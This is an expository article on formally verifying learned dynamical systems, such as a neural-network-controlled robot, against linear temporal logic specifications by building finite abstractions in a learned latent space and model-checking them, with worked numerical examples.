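# Checking learned dynamical models against temporal-logic specifications by finite abstraction

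## Learned models, temporal logic and the question to be answered

Formal verification of a dynamical system means proving mathematically that the system's behaviour over time meets a stated requirement. The methods were first developed for computer hardware and software, and engineers now also apply them to robots, vehicles, aircraft and power networks. When a system's state varies continuously, a standard approach is to replace the system with a finite graph, in which each node represents a region of states and each arrow a possible move between regions. An algorithm called a model checker then examines every path through the graph.

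Building such a graph has traditionally required precise equations, which engineers often lack or find too complicated to use. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, count a few hundred articles that work from recorded data instead. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*, add a step by using a neural network to compress the state to a few numbers before building the graph in the compressed space. The result is a verdict of yes, no or unknown for each region of starting states.

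One test system is a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A neural network steers it, using the direction to the goal and 24 range readings like those from a laser scanner, taken at evenly spaced headings with a maximum range of 5 units. The robot's own motion is simple, since the controller sets its velocity directly. But the readings count as part of the state, which makes the system 26-dimensional, and no usable equations describe it because the robot's next position depends on the function the network learned and on what the beams hit.

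### The system and the data

Reed and colleagues write any system of this kind as

x(k+1) = f(x(k)),

where x(k) is a list of n numbers, the state at step k, and f is a fixed function that takes each state to the next one. The controller sits inside f, so there is no steering left to choose and the only question is what the system will do. The function may be wholly unknown. They do assume that it is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant K the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than K times the distance between x and y. The robot already strains this assumption, because a range reading jumps when a beam slides off the edge of an obstacle.

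A trajectory is the infinite sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), …. Since f is deterministic, the starting state determines the whole trajectory. Instead of f, the analyst has a dataset of m state pairs (xᵢ, xᵢ⁺) with xᵢ⁺ = f(xᵢ), drawn independently from the same distribution. Each pair records only one step, so learning about a long run from this data requires chaining predicted steps, and the prediction errors accumulate along the chain.

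Requirements are stated in terms of regions of the state space. Within a bounded domain X, the analyst marks the relevant regions, such as the goal and the obstacles, and gives each region r an atomic proposition p that is true at a state x exactly when x lies in r. A labelling function L lists the propositions true at each state. Applying L to each state of a trajectory gives a sequence of labels called the trace, for example "nothing, nothing, goal, goal, and so on". Whether a trajectory meets a requirement depends only on its trace.

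### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for requirements on infinite traces. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its grammar has five clauses:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ○φ | φ U φ

A formula is thus an atomic proposition, or something built from smaller formulas with "not", "or", "next" (○) and "until" (U). To fix the meaning, write ωₖ for the part of the trajectory from step k onwards. Then:

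- p holds of ωₖ when p is among the labels of x(k).
- ¬φ holds of ωₖ when φ does not.
- φ ∨ ψ holds of ωₖ when at least one of φ and ψ does.
- ○φ holds of ωₖ when φ holds of ωₖ₊₁.
- φ U ψ holds of ωₖ when there is some step j ≥ k such that ψ holds of ωⱼ and φ holds of ωᵢ at every step i from k up to but not including j.

A trajectory satisfies a formula when the formula holds of ω₀. The remaining operators are shorthand. "φ and ψ" (φ ∧ ψ) stands for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), and "eventually φ" (◇φ) stands for true U φ. "Always φ" (□φ) stands for ¬◇¬φ, which means φ holds at every step.

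Three formulas will do for most purposes. The reach-avoid property is

¬p_unsafe U p_goal.

The formula is true when the trajectory enters the goal at some step j and has been outside the unsafe region at every step before j. A robot that stays safe but never reaches the goal therefore violates it. The formula doesn't constrain what happens after arrival, so a robot that reaches the goal and then drives into a wall still satisfies it. It also doesn't constrain the motion between steps, when a fast robot could clip a corner of the unsafe region.

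The propositions can be ordinary inequalities. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a unicycle in a 50 by 40 room as their running example. Its reach-avoid property requires it to come within 8 units of the point (40, 20), and until then to stay inside the room and more than 5 units from an obstacle centred at (25, 25).

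"Always safe" is

□¬p_unsafe,

which has no goal and no end. The longest of the three is

□¬p_unsafe ∧ ◇p_A ∧ ◇p_B,

always safe, and eventually visit A, and eventually visit B. The two visits may come in either order and need not last. This formula is a good deal harder on the robot than reach-avoid, because safety now has to hold for ever and because the controller that Reed and colleagues trained for the task has no memory: it cannot take account of having already been to A. In their examples the unsafe region includes everything outside the domain X, so leaving the map counts as a failure as well.

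### The verification question

Given the dataset, the regions and a formula φ, Reed and colleagues look for the largest set X₀ of starting states from which the trajectory is certain to satisfy φ. "Certain" means proved, although parts of their proof rely on random sampling and therefore carry a confidence level. In verification, the set of starting states is often fixed instead, and the question is whether every trajectory from it satisfies the formula.

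Since f is deterministic, the robot's trajectory from each starting state either satisfies φ or does not. An "unknown" verdict means only that the proof did not establish which.

An alternative to a proof is to run the robot from many starting points and watch for failures. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write that search algorithms are good at finding failures, that confidence grows with each run that does not fail, and that sampling is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. Covering every case, however, could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in 1970, when he said that tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent (quoted in a University of Washington lecture on testing).

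With temporal requirements there is the further trouble that a test run stops and a trajectory does not. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, on which some bad event never happens, from liveness properties, on which some good event eventually does. One recorded run can refute a safety property. No recorded run refutes a liveness property, because the good event might have come a minute later. Even for one starting state, then, a finite run settles only part of the matter:

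| Requirement | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | Yes, by reaching the goal safely | Only by entering the unsafe region before the goal |
| Always safe | No | Yes, by entering the unsafe region |
| Always safe, visit A, visit B | No | Only by entering the unsafe region |

(A run that returned exactly to an earlier state would be an exception, since a deterministic system then repeats itself for ever. With 26 real-valued coordinates it would be unwise to wait for one.)

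Statistics could perhaps replace exhaustive coverage. Peper and colleagues apply this idea to the unicycle. They divide its three-dimensional state space into 1,000 equal boxes, draw 10,000 states at random, and record the box each state starts in and the box it moves to. A move that never appears may be impossible or only rare, and the sample does not show which. But it does give a bound on the total probability of all unseen moves. If 12 moves appeared exactly once, the bound is about 0.0935 with 95% confidence. They conclude that the sample contains every move whose probability is at least 0.1.

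That conclusion is correct, but the guarantee covers no moves in this example, because each box holds a thousandth of the probability and so no single move can have a probability above 0.001. By the same formula, lowering the threshold to 0.001 would take at least 85 million samples, and the guarantee would still not cover any move that only part of a box makes. A model checker needs every possible move, because a missing one could be part of the only path to a collision.

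### Why a grid over the full state fails

The thousand boxes come from ten intervals on each of three axes. Ten intervals per axis give 10ⁿ boxes in n dimensions, which is 100 boxes in two dimensions, a million in six, and 10²⁶ in the robot's 26 dimensions. A computer that handled a billion boxes a second would need about three billion years to visit each box once, without computing any arrows. Using only two intervals per axis would still give 67 million boxes in 26 dimensions, and would reduce each range reading to "near" or "far", which is too crude to prove anything about a collision.

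Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either. Samari and colleagues describe methods that take at least one sample in every box and use Lipschitz continuity to extend what they learn there to the rest of the box. These methods have the advantage of giving non-probabilistic guarantees for deterministic systems, but the number of samples they need grows as fast as the number of boxes.

The robot's case is less hopeless than it looks because most of those 10²⁶ boxes contain no state that can occur. When the obstacles in a room don't move, the robot's position determines all 24 range readings, so the possible states lie on a roughly two-dimensional sheet within the 26-dimensional space. Reed and colleagues conjecture that a two-dimensional description could model the system well.

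### Encoders and latent dynamics

An encoder is a function h that maps the full state x to a point z = h(x) with fewer coordinates. The space containing z is called the latent space. For the robot, h is a neural network that takes 26 numbers, passes them through layers of width 1,024, 512, 256 and 128, and outputs two numbers, so dividing each axis into ten intervals gives only 100 boxes. A decoder is a second network that maps latent points back to full states. It is used mainly in training, where requiring it to reconstruct x from z keeps the encoder from discarding too much information. A latent dynamics model predicts z(k+1) from z(k).

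Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, traces this arrangement to turbulence research, where engineers extracted the dominant patterns of a flow from data and then solved a small set of equations for how strongly each pattern was present. Some of those methods had formulas that bounded the prediction error in advance, but learned latent models mostly lack such bounds.

They need them, too. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what it would take for a latent model to be faithful. Encoding a state and then predicting must give the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding, which for a system without free inputs is the condition

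ĝ(h(x)) = h(f(x)) for every state x,

with ĝ as the latent dynamics model. The encoder must also send different states to different latent points. They tested three well-known learned models on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and found that none of them solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. Some earned high rewards while their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps. On the pole task, models that worked from camera images had drifted away from the real motion within 0.6 seconds. These were agents built to earn reward or to plan, and nobody had designed them for verification, but the result does rule out one tempting shortcut: a controller's success is not evidence that the latent model behind it predicts well.

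A proof therefore requires a bound on the latent model's error. Samari and colleagues regard this as the weak point of every method that first fits a model and then verifies it, because the mismatch between the model and the true system is hard to quantify. Compression adds another difficulty, because two states can share a latent point while their successors do not. The latent dynamics must then give a set of next points, whereas f gives only one next state.

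### The pipeline

Reed and colleagues train the encoder on one set of state pairs, then use it to map a separate set into the latent space. They fit the latent dynamics to these mapped pairs by Gaussian process regression, which gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. They also map the goal, the obstacles and the domain through the encoder, with a margin for error, and divide the latent domain into finitely many cells. These cells are the nodes of a graph, with an arrow from one cell to another wherever the predictions and their error bounds leave the move possible. A cell receives the label of a region only if it is certain to belong to that region. A model checker then marks each cell "yes" if every path from it satisfies the formula, "no" if none does, and "unknown" if some do and some do not. If the encoder maps a full state into a "yes" cell, the guarantee also holds for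 the real trajectory from that state. A patch of "yes" cells in the two-dimensional latent space therefore identifies a set of starting states in the full 26-dimensional space. Reed and colleagues warn that one cannot conclude from a "no" that the real trajectory violates the formula.

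## Finite abstractions and why a proof on one carries over

The graph that the model checker examines is much simpler than the robot, and many of its paths match no motion the robot could make. A proof about all of its paths still holds for the robot, provided that the graph has an arrow for every transition the robot can make and that its labels are cautious. This argument is older than learned models and doesn't depend on how the arrows were obtained.

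### The transition system

Reed and colleagues use a nondeterministic transition system, which has four parts, (Q, T, L, AP):

- Q is a finite set of states, with one for each cell and an extra one, q_u, for everything that lies in no cell.
- T(q, q′) is 1 if there is an arrow from q to q′, and 0 if not.
- AP is a set of atomic propositions.
- L gives each q its label, a subset of AP.

A path from q₀ is an infinite sequence q₀q₁q₂… in which every step follows an arrow. Its labels form a trace, so an LTL formula is true or false of a path just as it is of a trajectory. "Nondeterministic" means that a cell may have several successors; the arrows have no probabilities.

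Every full state x belongs to exactly one member of Q. If x is in the domain X and the encoder maps it into a cell, x belongs to that cell. Otherwise it belongs to q_u. Without an encoder, the cells are boxes in the full space, and nothing below changes.

The state q_u is absorbing, meaning its only arrow leads back to itself, and its label is empty. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) uses this convention for systems with random noise and counts a run as a success only if it stays inside the domain. With this convention, the analyst doesn't have to model the system outside X, where there may be no data. However, a path can never return from q_u, even if the real trajectory leaves X for a moment and comes back.

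### Which arrows to draw

The abstraction must have an arrow from q to q′, written T(q, q′) = 1, whenever some state in q moves in one step to a state in q′. It may also have extra arrows, so an analyst who can't rule out a move draws the arrow. A later section explains how to decide from data whether a move can be ruled out.

A cell can have several successors, even though f gives each state only one, because states in the same cell can move to different cells. Suppose the system x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) runs on the interval [0, 4), divided into four cells of width 1. In the cell [3, 4), the state 3.9 moves to 3.12 and stays in the cell, while 3.1 moves to 2.48, which is in [2, 3). The abstraction therefore needs an arrow from [3, 4) to itself and another to [2, 3).

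Peper and colleagues counted successors in some deterministic systems, including a linear system with two variables, divided into 10,000 cells. When they recorded only the moves seen in samples, a cell had 3.3 successors on average. When they enclosed each cell's image in a box and counted every cell the box touched, the average was 4.1. The true average lies in between, because sampling can only undercount successors and the boxes can only overcount them. For their unicycle, with 216,000 cells, the two averages were 6.7 and 9.6, and at least one cell had 22 successors in the samples alone.

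In a latent space, even a cell containing a single point might need two outgoing transitions, because states that map to the same point can have different successors.

### Every trajectory has a matching path

We say that q matches x if x belongs to q or if q is q_u. Path inclusion is the claim that for every trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), … there is a path q₀q₁q₂…, starting in the cell containing x(0), such that qₖ matches x(k) at every step k. The proof is by induction on k.

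At step 0, let q₀ be the member of Q to which x(0) belongs, which exists because the cells and q_u together cover everything. Now suppose that the path has a match at step k. If qₖ is q_u, let qₖ₊₁ also be q_u, since q_u matches any state. If qₖ is an ordinary cell, then x(k) belongs to it, and the next state f(x(k)) belongs to some member q′ of Q. By the rule for arrows, T(qₖ, q′) = 1, so letting qₖ₊₁ be q′ gives the path a match at step k+1.

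Letting q_u match every state is a small repair to Reed and colleagues' definition, which requires the path to always be in the cell that contains the encoded state. No path can do that for a trajectory that leaves the domain and returns, because q_u has no arrow back. The weaker match is enough for their theorem, since q_u has an empty label and so implies nothing about the state.

### Two propositions for each region

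When a cell lies only partly inside a region, whether to give it that region's label depends on whether the proposition is negated in the formula. In ¬p_unsafe U p_goal, p_unsafe is negated, so it must be attached to every cell that touches the unsafe region. If it were attached only to cells that are entirely unsafe, a cell half covered by an obstacle would count as safe. The proposition p_goal is not negated and must be attached only to cells entirely inside the goal, because otherwise reaching a cell that merely touches the goal would count as an arrival.

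Cauchi and colleagues solve the problem with two propositions for each region r, and Reed and colleagues adopt the solution:

- p_r, "surely inside": every state belonging to the cell lies in r.
- n_r, "surely outside": every state belonging to the cell lies in X but not in r.

(In the latent space, "surely" means with a stated confidence, because Reed and colleagues locate the regions there by sampling.) A real state in X has exactly one of the two. A cell that straddles the border of r has neither. In consequence, whenever x belongs to q, every proposition in the label of q is also true of x:

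L(q) ⊆ L(x).

The same asymmetry is familiar from program abstraction. *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (Gazda and Willemse, 2012) labels each concrete state with exactly one of p and ¬p, and each abstract state with at most one.

The formula has to change to suit the new propositions. First the analyst pushes every negation inwards until it stands directly before a proposition, a form that logicians call negation normal form. The rules are

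¬¬φ = φ
¬(φ ∧ ψ) = ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ
¬(φ ∨ ψ) = ¬φ ∧ ¬ψ
¬○φ = ○¬φ
¬◇φ = □¬φ
¬□φ = ◇¬φ
¬(φ U ψ) = ¬φ R ¬ψ

The last rule needs a new operator, "release". The formula φ R ψ is true when ψ holds at every step up to and including the first step where φ holds, or at every step if φ never holds. The analyst then replaces each ¬p_r with n_r. The resulting formula, φ̄, contains no negation.

In the reach-avoid property, the negation already applies directly to an atomic proposition, so the property becomes n_unsafe U p_goal. "Always safe, visit A, visit B" becomes □n_unsafe ∧ ◇p_A ∧ ◇p_B. A requirement never to step straight from A to B is first written as ¬◇(p_A ∧ ○p_B). Pushing the negation inward gives □(¬p_A ∨ ○¬p_B), and replacing the negated propositions gives □(n_A ∨ ○n_B).

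The replacement predates Cauchi and colleagues' work. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) also puts formulas into negation normal form and substitutes new propositions for negated ones, but does so to design controllers. Peper and colleagues arrive at the same translation using "must" and "may", so that p becomes "p must hold in this cell" and ¬p becomes "it is not the case that p may hold in this cell".

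Because of the translation, an abstraction can fail to prove even a tautology. The formula p_A ∨ ¬p_A is true of every state, but its translation, p_A ∨ n_A, is false of a cell that straddles the border of A. Cauchi and colleagues write that φ and φ̄ have the same satisfying traces. This is right for labels of real states inside X, but for labels of cells it holds only when the cells' borders follow the regions' borders. Their correctness theorem assumes such borders, and without them they keep only the lower bound on the probability of success.

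### The theorem

If every path from q satisfies φ̄, then every trajectory that starts in a state belonging to q satisfies φ.

To prove this, take any such trajectory and its matching path. By assumption, the path satisfies φ̄. At each step, every proposition in the path's label is also true of the real state, and others may be true too. These extra true propositions can't make φ̄ false, which we can show by building φ̄ up from its parts. A single proposition that is true of the path is true of the trajectory. If two formulas carry over from path to trajectory, so do their "and" and their "or". If a formula carries over from every step, so does "next" of it. For "until", the second formula holds on the path at some step j, so it also holds on the trajectory at step j, and the first formula carries over at every step before j. The same reasoning covers "release", "always" and "eventually".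 So the trajectory satisfies φ̄. Since a state with the proposition n_r lies outside r, the trajectory also satisfies φ.

Only the matching path matters for any one trajectory, but nobody knows in advance which path that is, so the model checker has to examine them all. Extra arrows add paths, which makes the condition harder to meet, but if it is met, the conclusion still holds. Reed and colleagues prove the contrapositive, that a trajectory that violates the formula always has a matching path that also violates it.

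Peper and colleagues list four mistakes typical of inexperienced modellers, and each breaks a specific step of this proof. If the cells don't cover all the states, the base case of the induction fails. If an arrow is missing, either because the modeller overlooked it or deleted it as implausible without proof, the induction step fails. If the translated formula is too weak, satisfying it no longer implies φ.

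### A two-cell example

Let x(k+1) be the smaller of 1.1x(k) and 1.9, for x in [0, 2), and let the unsafe region be [1.6, 2). A trajectory that starts at 0 stays there. Every other trajectory enters the unsafe region and ends up at 1.9. With the two cells A = [0, 1) and B = [1, 2), the correct arrows are A→A, A→B and B→B. A carries n_unsafe, and B carries neither proposition because only part of it is unsafe. The formula □n_unsafe fails on every path that reaches B, so the model checker correctly finds no proof for A.

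Suppose the analyst labels B by its midpoint, 1.5, which is safe. B then gets the label n_unsafe, every path satisfies the formula, and the model checker reports that all trajectories are safe forever. In fact, only the trajectory that starts at 0 is. The inclusion L(q) ⊆ L(x) fails for states from 1.6 upwards.

Suppose instead that the labels are right, but the analyst looks for the arrows from A by testing only the ten points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. All ten stay in A, and the largest, 0.9, moves to 0.99. The test misses the arrow A→B because only states above about 0.909 move to B. The only remaining path from A is A A A …, so the model checker certifies the whole cell as safe, although a trajectory from 0.95 is in the unsafe region after six steps. Missing the arrow A→A as well would be worse, because A would then have no infinite path and "every path from A satisfies φ̄" would be true for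 any formula φ̄.

### Matching in both directions

The converse of the theorem is false. In the system x(k+1) = 0.8x(k), let the cell [0, 1) be the goal. Every trajectory reaches it within seven steps. But the abstraction has an arrow from [3, 4) to itself, which allows a path that stays in [3, 4) forever, so the model checker cannot prove ◇p_goal from there. The abstraction needs this arrow because the state 3.9 moves to 3.12, which is in the same cell. But the path is spurious, because no trajectory follows the arrow twice in a row.

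A relation is a simulation if every move of the system has a matching arrow in the abstraction, with compatible labels. It is a bisimulation if, in addition, the labels are exact and every arrow from q is a move that each state belonging to q can make. Under a bisimulation, an LTL formula holds for the abstraction if and only if it holds for the system, which is why *Vulnerability Analysis for Complex Networks Using Aggressive Abstraction* (2010) describes bisimulation as a powerful way to simplify finite systems. Samari and colleagues similarly distinguish sound abstractions, where success on the abstraction is sufficient for success on the system, from complete ones, where it is also necessary.

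For a deterministic system, a bisimulation requires all the states in a cell to move into a single cell. A standard algorithm for finding such cells looks for two cells q and q′ such that only part of q moves into q′, splits q into the part that does and the part that doesn't, and repeats until no such pair is left. In the shrinking system, it starts with two cells, the goal [0, 1) and the rest, [1, 4). States below 1.25 reach the goal in one step, so the first split is at 1.25. The second is at 1.5625. After six splits there are eight cells, each cell above the goal moves into the next one down, and the model checker can prove ◇p_goal from all eight.

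The algorithm never stops on the growing system of the two-cell example. It splits at about 1.45, 1.32, 1.20 and so on towards 0. Choosing the cells differently would not help. The nearer a state is to 0, the more steps it takes to become unsafe, and there is no upper limit. If two states take different numbers of steps, some formula of the form ○○…○p_unsafe is true at one and false at the other, so they must be in different cells. Infinitely many cells are therefore needed.

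There is a more general reason why most continuous systems have no finite bisimulation. In a finite graph with one arrow out of each node, every path eventually enters a cycle, so a deterministic system with a finite bisimulation can only have traces that eventually repeat. Rotating the plane about the origin by an irrational fraction of a full turn at each step, with the single proposition "in the upper half", produces traces that never settle into a repeating pattern.

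According to Belta's lecture slides in *Formal Methods for Dynamical Systems*, the algorithm has to terminate, and a computer has to be able to calculate exactly which states move into a given cell. Both are possible only for very restricted classes of systems, such as timed automata, which are finite machines with clocks. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (2020) mentions another favourable case, controllable linear systems in discrete time, which suitable inputs can steer from any state to any other. The robot has no free input, and since f is unknown, not even the first split could be exact.

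### From programs to symbolic control

Computer scientists developed abstraction to analyse programs. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of its values, such as "positive" or "even", instead of on the values themselves. Gazda and Willemse compare several later families of abstract models. Some have two kinds of arrow, "may" for moves that are possible and "must" for moves that certainly exist. A model with both kinds can refute a formula as well as prove one. The transition system of Reed and colleagues has only "may" arrows.

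Belta traces how researchers relaxed their requirements to handle continuous systems. Bouajjani, Fernandez and Halbwachs published the splitting algorithm in 1991, and over the next decade researchers identified the few continuous systems on which it terminates. In 2001 Lafferriere, Pappas and Yovine, and separately Chutinan and Krogh, no longer required termination. Their methods run the model checker after each split and stop as soon as it finds a proof. A year later Tiwari and Khanna also gave up exact calculation and accepted graphs with extra arrows. Such graphs only simulate the system, so only the one-way theorem applies to them.

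Control engineers adopted the same graphs to choose inputs as well as to check behaviour, and the field became known as symbolic control. Cauchi and colleagues extended the method to noisy systems by giving each arrow a lower and upper bound on its probability. In the general scheme Samari and colleagues describe, an analyst with a high-dimensional system first builds a model with fewer variables, divides that model's state space into cells, and then carries the result back to the original system. Reed and colleagues follow the same order.

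## Yes, no and unknown: definitions and computation

Once the graph has its arrows and labels, the remaining work is to sort its cells. With φ̄ as the translated formula, the one without negations, a cell q is

- a yes cell if every path from q satisfies φ̄,
- a no cell if no path from q satisfies φ̄,
- an unknown cell if some paths from q satisfy φ̄ and others do not.

Reed and colleagues call the three sets Q_yes, Q_no and Q_?, where Q_? contains the cells in neither of the other two. Every cell gets exactly one verdict if at least one path starts from it. A cell with no successor would have no paths, so it would count as both yes and no. For this reason Yordanov and Belta (2010), in *Formal Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, allow only graphs in which every node has a successor. A sound abstraction always meets this condition, because every real state has a next state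 and q_u leads back to itself.

A cell is labelled "unknown" whether just one of millions of paths from it violates the specification or all but one do, so the label doesn't mean that satisfaction and violation are equally likely.

### Two checks for three verdicts

An ordinary model checker checks whether every path from a starting node satisfies the formula. If not, it returns a counterexample, a path that violates the formula. Failure means only that at least one such path exists, so it covers both the no cells and the unknown cells. Peper and colleagues accordingly describe a cell with a counterexample as "not verified", which is weaker than saying that the system violates the requirement. Belta, Yordanov and Aydin Gol (2017), in *Largest Finite Satisfying Region*, likewise sort the states of a finite system into two sets, satisfying and non-satisfying.

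To get three sets, the analyst runs the model checker again on the negated formula, ¬φ̄:

| Does every path satisfy φ̄? | Does every path satisfy ¬φ̄? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | yes |
| No | Yes | no |
| No | No | unknown |

Yordanov and Belta apply this approach to piecewise affine systems, which use a different linear map plus a constant in each of several regions. Their algorithm checks every cell against the formula and its negation, then splits only the cells that neither check settles. Splitting a settled cell would be useless because all its parts would have the same verdict.

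The second check has to use the negation of φ̄, which can differ in truth value from the translation of ¬φ on a cell that straddles a region's border. What a "no" proves about the real system depends on this difference.

Some methods omit the second check. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes a fast algorithm that propagates lower and upper bounds on the state step by step, then tests whether the bounds guarantee the required inequality. It returns "True" if they do and "Unknown" otherwise, even when the bounds prove that the inequality fails.

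### Reach-avoid with two growing sets

For the reach-avoid property, n_unsafe U p_goal, a short calculation on the graph can replace the model checker. Let G be the set of cells with the label p_goal, and S the set of cells with the label n_unsafe. The calculation grows two sets of cells from the goal:

Y₀ = G
Yᵢ₊₁ = Yᵢ plus every cell in S that has all its successors in Yᵢ

R₀ = G
Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ plus every cell in S that has at least one successor in Rᵢ

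Both sequences only grow, and there are finitely many cells, so each sequence stops changing after at most as many rounds as there are cells. Its final set is a fixed point, meaning that another round would add nothing. If Y and R are the two final sets, the yes cells are those in Y, the no cells are those outside R, and the unknown cells are those in R but not in Y.

Y contains exactly the cells from which every path reaches the goal safely. If a cell joined Y in round i, all its successors had joined earlier, so every path from it reaches the goal within i steps and crosses only safe cells on the way. Any cell outside Y has at least one bad path. If the cell isn't in S, every path from it fails at once. If it is in S, it must have a successor outside Y, because otherwise it would have joined. Repeating the argument from that successor gives a path that never enters the goal and either reaches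 a cell outside S or goes on forever.

R contains exactly the cells from which some path reaches the goal safely. A cell that joined R in round i has such a path of i steps. Conversely, if a cell has such a path, the last cell before the goal joins R by round 1, the one before it by round 2, and so on back to the starting cell.

The calculation is fast. For each cell, the computer counts the successors not yet in Y and lowers the count when one joins. It handles each arrow once for Y and once for R, so the running time is proportional to the number of arrows. In a three-dimensional example from Reed and colleagues, computing the arrows took 564 seconds and the check took less than one second. Belta lists fixed-point algorithms of this kind as a shortcut for nondeterministic graphs when a finite run is enough to confirm the formula, as it is for reach-avoid.

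### A worked example

Let the system be

x(k+1) = 2x(k) − 3.5,

with the goal below 1 and the unsafe region from 7 up. There is no encoder and no learning error, so the arrows are exact. Take the domain to be [−2, 8), which gives ten cells of width 1, with q_u for everything outside. The three cells below 1 are goal cells, and [7, 8) is the only unsafe one. The cells follow the borders of both regions, so the labels are exact too.

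Each step doubles the length of an interval. The cell [3, 4), for instance, moves to [2.5, 4.5), which overlaps three cells, so it gets three arrows. The cells between the goal and the unsafe region come out as follows:

| Cell | Its states move into | Successors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2) | [−1.5, 0.5) | [−2, −1), [−1, 0), [0, 1) | yes |
| [2, 3) | [0.5, 2.5) | [0, 1), [1, 2), [2, 3) | unknown |
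| [3, 4) | [2.5, 4.5) | [2, 3), [3, 4), [4, 5) | unknown |
| [4, 5) | [4.5, 6.5) | [4, 5), [5, 6), [6, 7) | no |
| [5, 6) | [6.5, 8.5) | [6, 7), [7, 8), q_u | no |
| [6, 7) | [8.5, 10.5) | q_u | no |

The set Y starts as the three goal cells. Round 1 adds [1, 2), because all its successors are goal cells. In round 2, the only candidate is [2, 3), but one of its successors is [2, 3) itself, which is not in Y. Round 2 therefore adds nothing, and the yes cells are those below 2.

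The set R starts from the same three cells. In round 1, [1, 2) and [2, 3) are added, since each has an arrow into the goal. In round 2, [3, 4) is added because it has an arrow to [2, 3). The cell [4, 5) has arrows only to itself and to higher cells, and the cells above it lead only upwards or out of the domain, so no more cells are added. Every cell from 4 up is a no cell, as is q_u. The unknown cells are the two in R but not in Y, [2, 3) and [3, 4).

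### What the real trajectories do

This system is simple enough to solve exactly. The state 3.5 stays where it is, and the distance of any other state from 3.5 doubles at every step:

x(k) − 3.5 = 2ᵏ(x(0) − 3.5).

So every trajectory starting below 3.5 moves down until it reaches the goal, and every trajectory starting above it moves up until it becomes unsafe. The trajectory from 3.5 reaches neither the goal nor an unsafe state, which also violates the property. The no verdicts are therefore true of the real system here, although this is not guaranteed in general.

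The two unknown cells are unknown for different reasons. In [3, 4), states below 3.5 reach the goal and the others do not, so neither yes nor no would be correct for the whole cell. In [2, 3), every state reaches the goal within three steps. For example, the trajectory from 2.9 goes through 2.3 and 1.1 to −1.3. The only bad paths from [2, 3) follow its self-loop (the arrow from the cell to itself) forever. These paths are spurious, like the endless stay in [3, 4) in the shrinking system x(k+1) = 0.8x(k).

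Peper and colleagues propose deleting the self-loop once the modeller has proved that every trajectory leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. The proof follows the cell forward and keeps only the part that is still inside. States in [2, 3) move into [0.5, 2.5), and the part still in the cell is [2, 2.5). This part moves into [0.5, 1.5), which is entirely outside the cell. Every trajectory therefore leaves within two steps, and the modeller can delete the loop. The remaining successors of [2, 3) are all yes cells, so it becomes a yes cell too. The procedure correctly keeps the self-loop on [3, 4), because the image of that cell, [2.5, 4.5), contains the whole cell.

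Deleting a self-loop is safe only for formulas without "next". The trajectory from 2.9 spends two consecutive steps in [2, 3), so after the deletion no path matches it step for step. A path that omits the repeated cell still exists, and formulas whose only temporal operators are "until", "always" and "eventually" have the same truth value on that path as on the trajectory. With "next", however, the model checker would certify on the altered graph that every state in [2, 3) is below 2 one step later, which is false for 2.9.

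Peper and colleagues also offer a version based on sampling. Their example simulates 100 trajectories from random states in a cell, and all of them leave within ten steps. By their formula, this gives 90% confidence that at least 97.7% of the states in the cell do the same (they print 79% because they put 10 in the formula instead of 100). This is weaker than a proof, and on [3, 4) it would probably lead to a mistake. Only about one state in a thousand stays in that cell for ten steps, so all 100 trajectories would leave in nine trials out of ten. The modeller would then delete a loop that the trajectory from 3.5 follows forever, and the model checker could prove the false claim that every trajectory eventually leaves [3, 4).

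### Checking any LTL formula

The two growing sets handle only reach-avoid specifications. The general method translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite trace one label at a time. The automaton has a starting state, rules for which states may come next after each label, and some states marked as accepting. It accepts a trace if it can read the whole trace while visiting accepting states infinitely often. For any LTL formula, there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it (*Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, 2012).

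Four automaton states are enough for "always safe, visit A, visit B", or □n_unsafe ∧ ◇p_A ∧ ◇p_B. They record whether the path has so far visited neither region, only A, only B, or both, and the last is the accepting state. If a label lacks n_unsafe, the automaton has no next move and rejects the trace.

The product is a larger graph that combines the graph and the automaton. Each node is a pair (q, s) of a cell q and an automaton state s. There is an arrow from (q, s) to (q′, s′) if T(q, q′) = 1 and the automaton can move from s to s′ when it reads the label of q. A path through the product is therefore a path through the cells together with one way for the automaton to read that path's trace.

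Let s₀ be the automaton's starting state. Some path from q satisfies the formula exactly when a route from (q, s₀) leads to an accepting pair that lies on a cycle. Following such a route and then going round the cycle forever gives a satisfying path. Conversely, a path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit one of them twice, because the product is finite, and the part between the two visits is a cycle. A route followed by a cycle is called a lasso. Hosseini and colleagues also search for lassos, in systems of neural agents with memory.

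The analyst searches twice, using the automaton for φ̄ to look for good paths and the automaton for ¬φ̄ to look for bad ones. The usual model-checking procedure searches only for bad paths. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* describes it as testing whether the negated formula's automaton accepts any of the system's traces.

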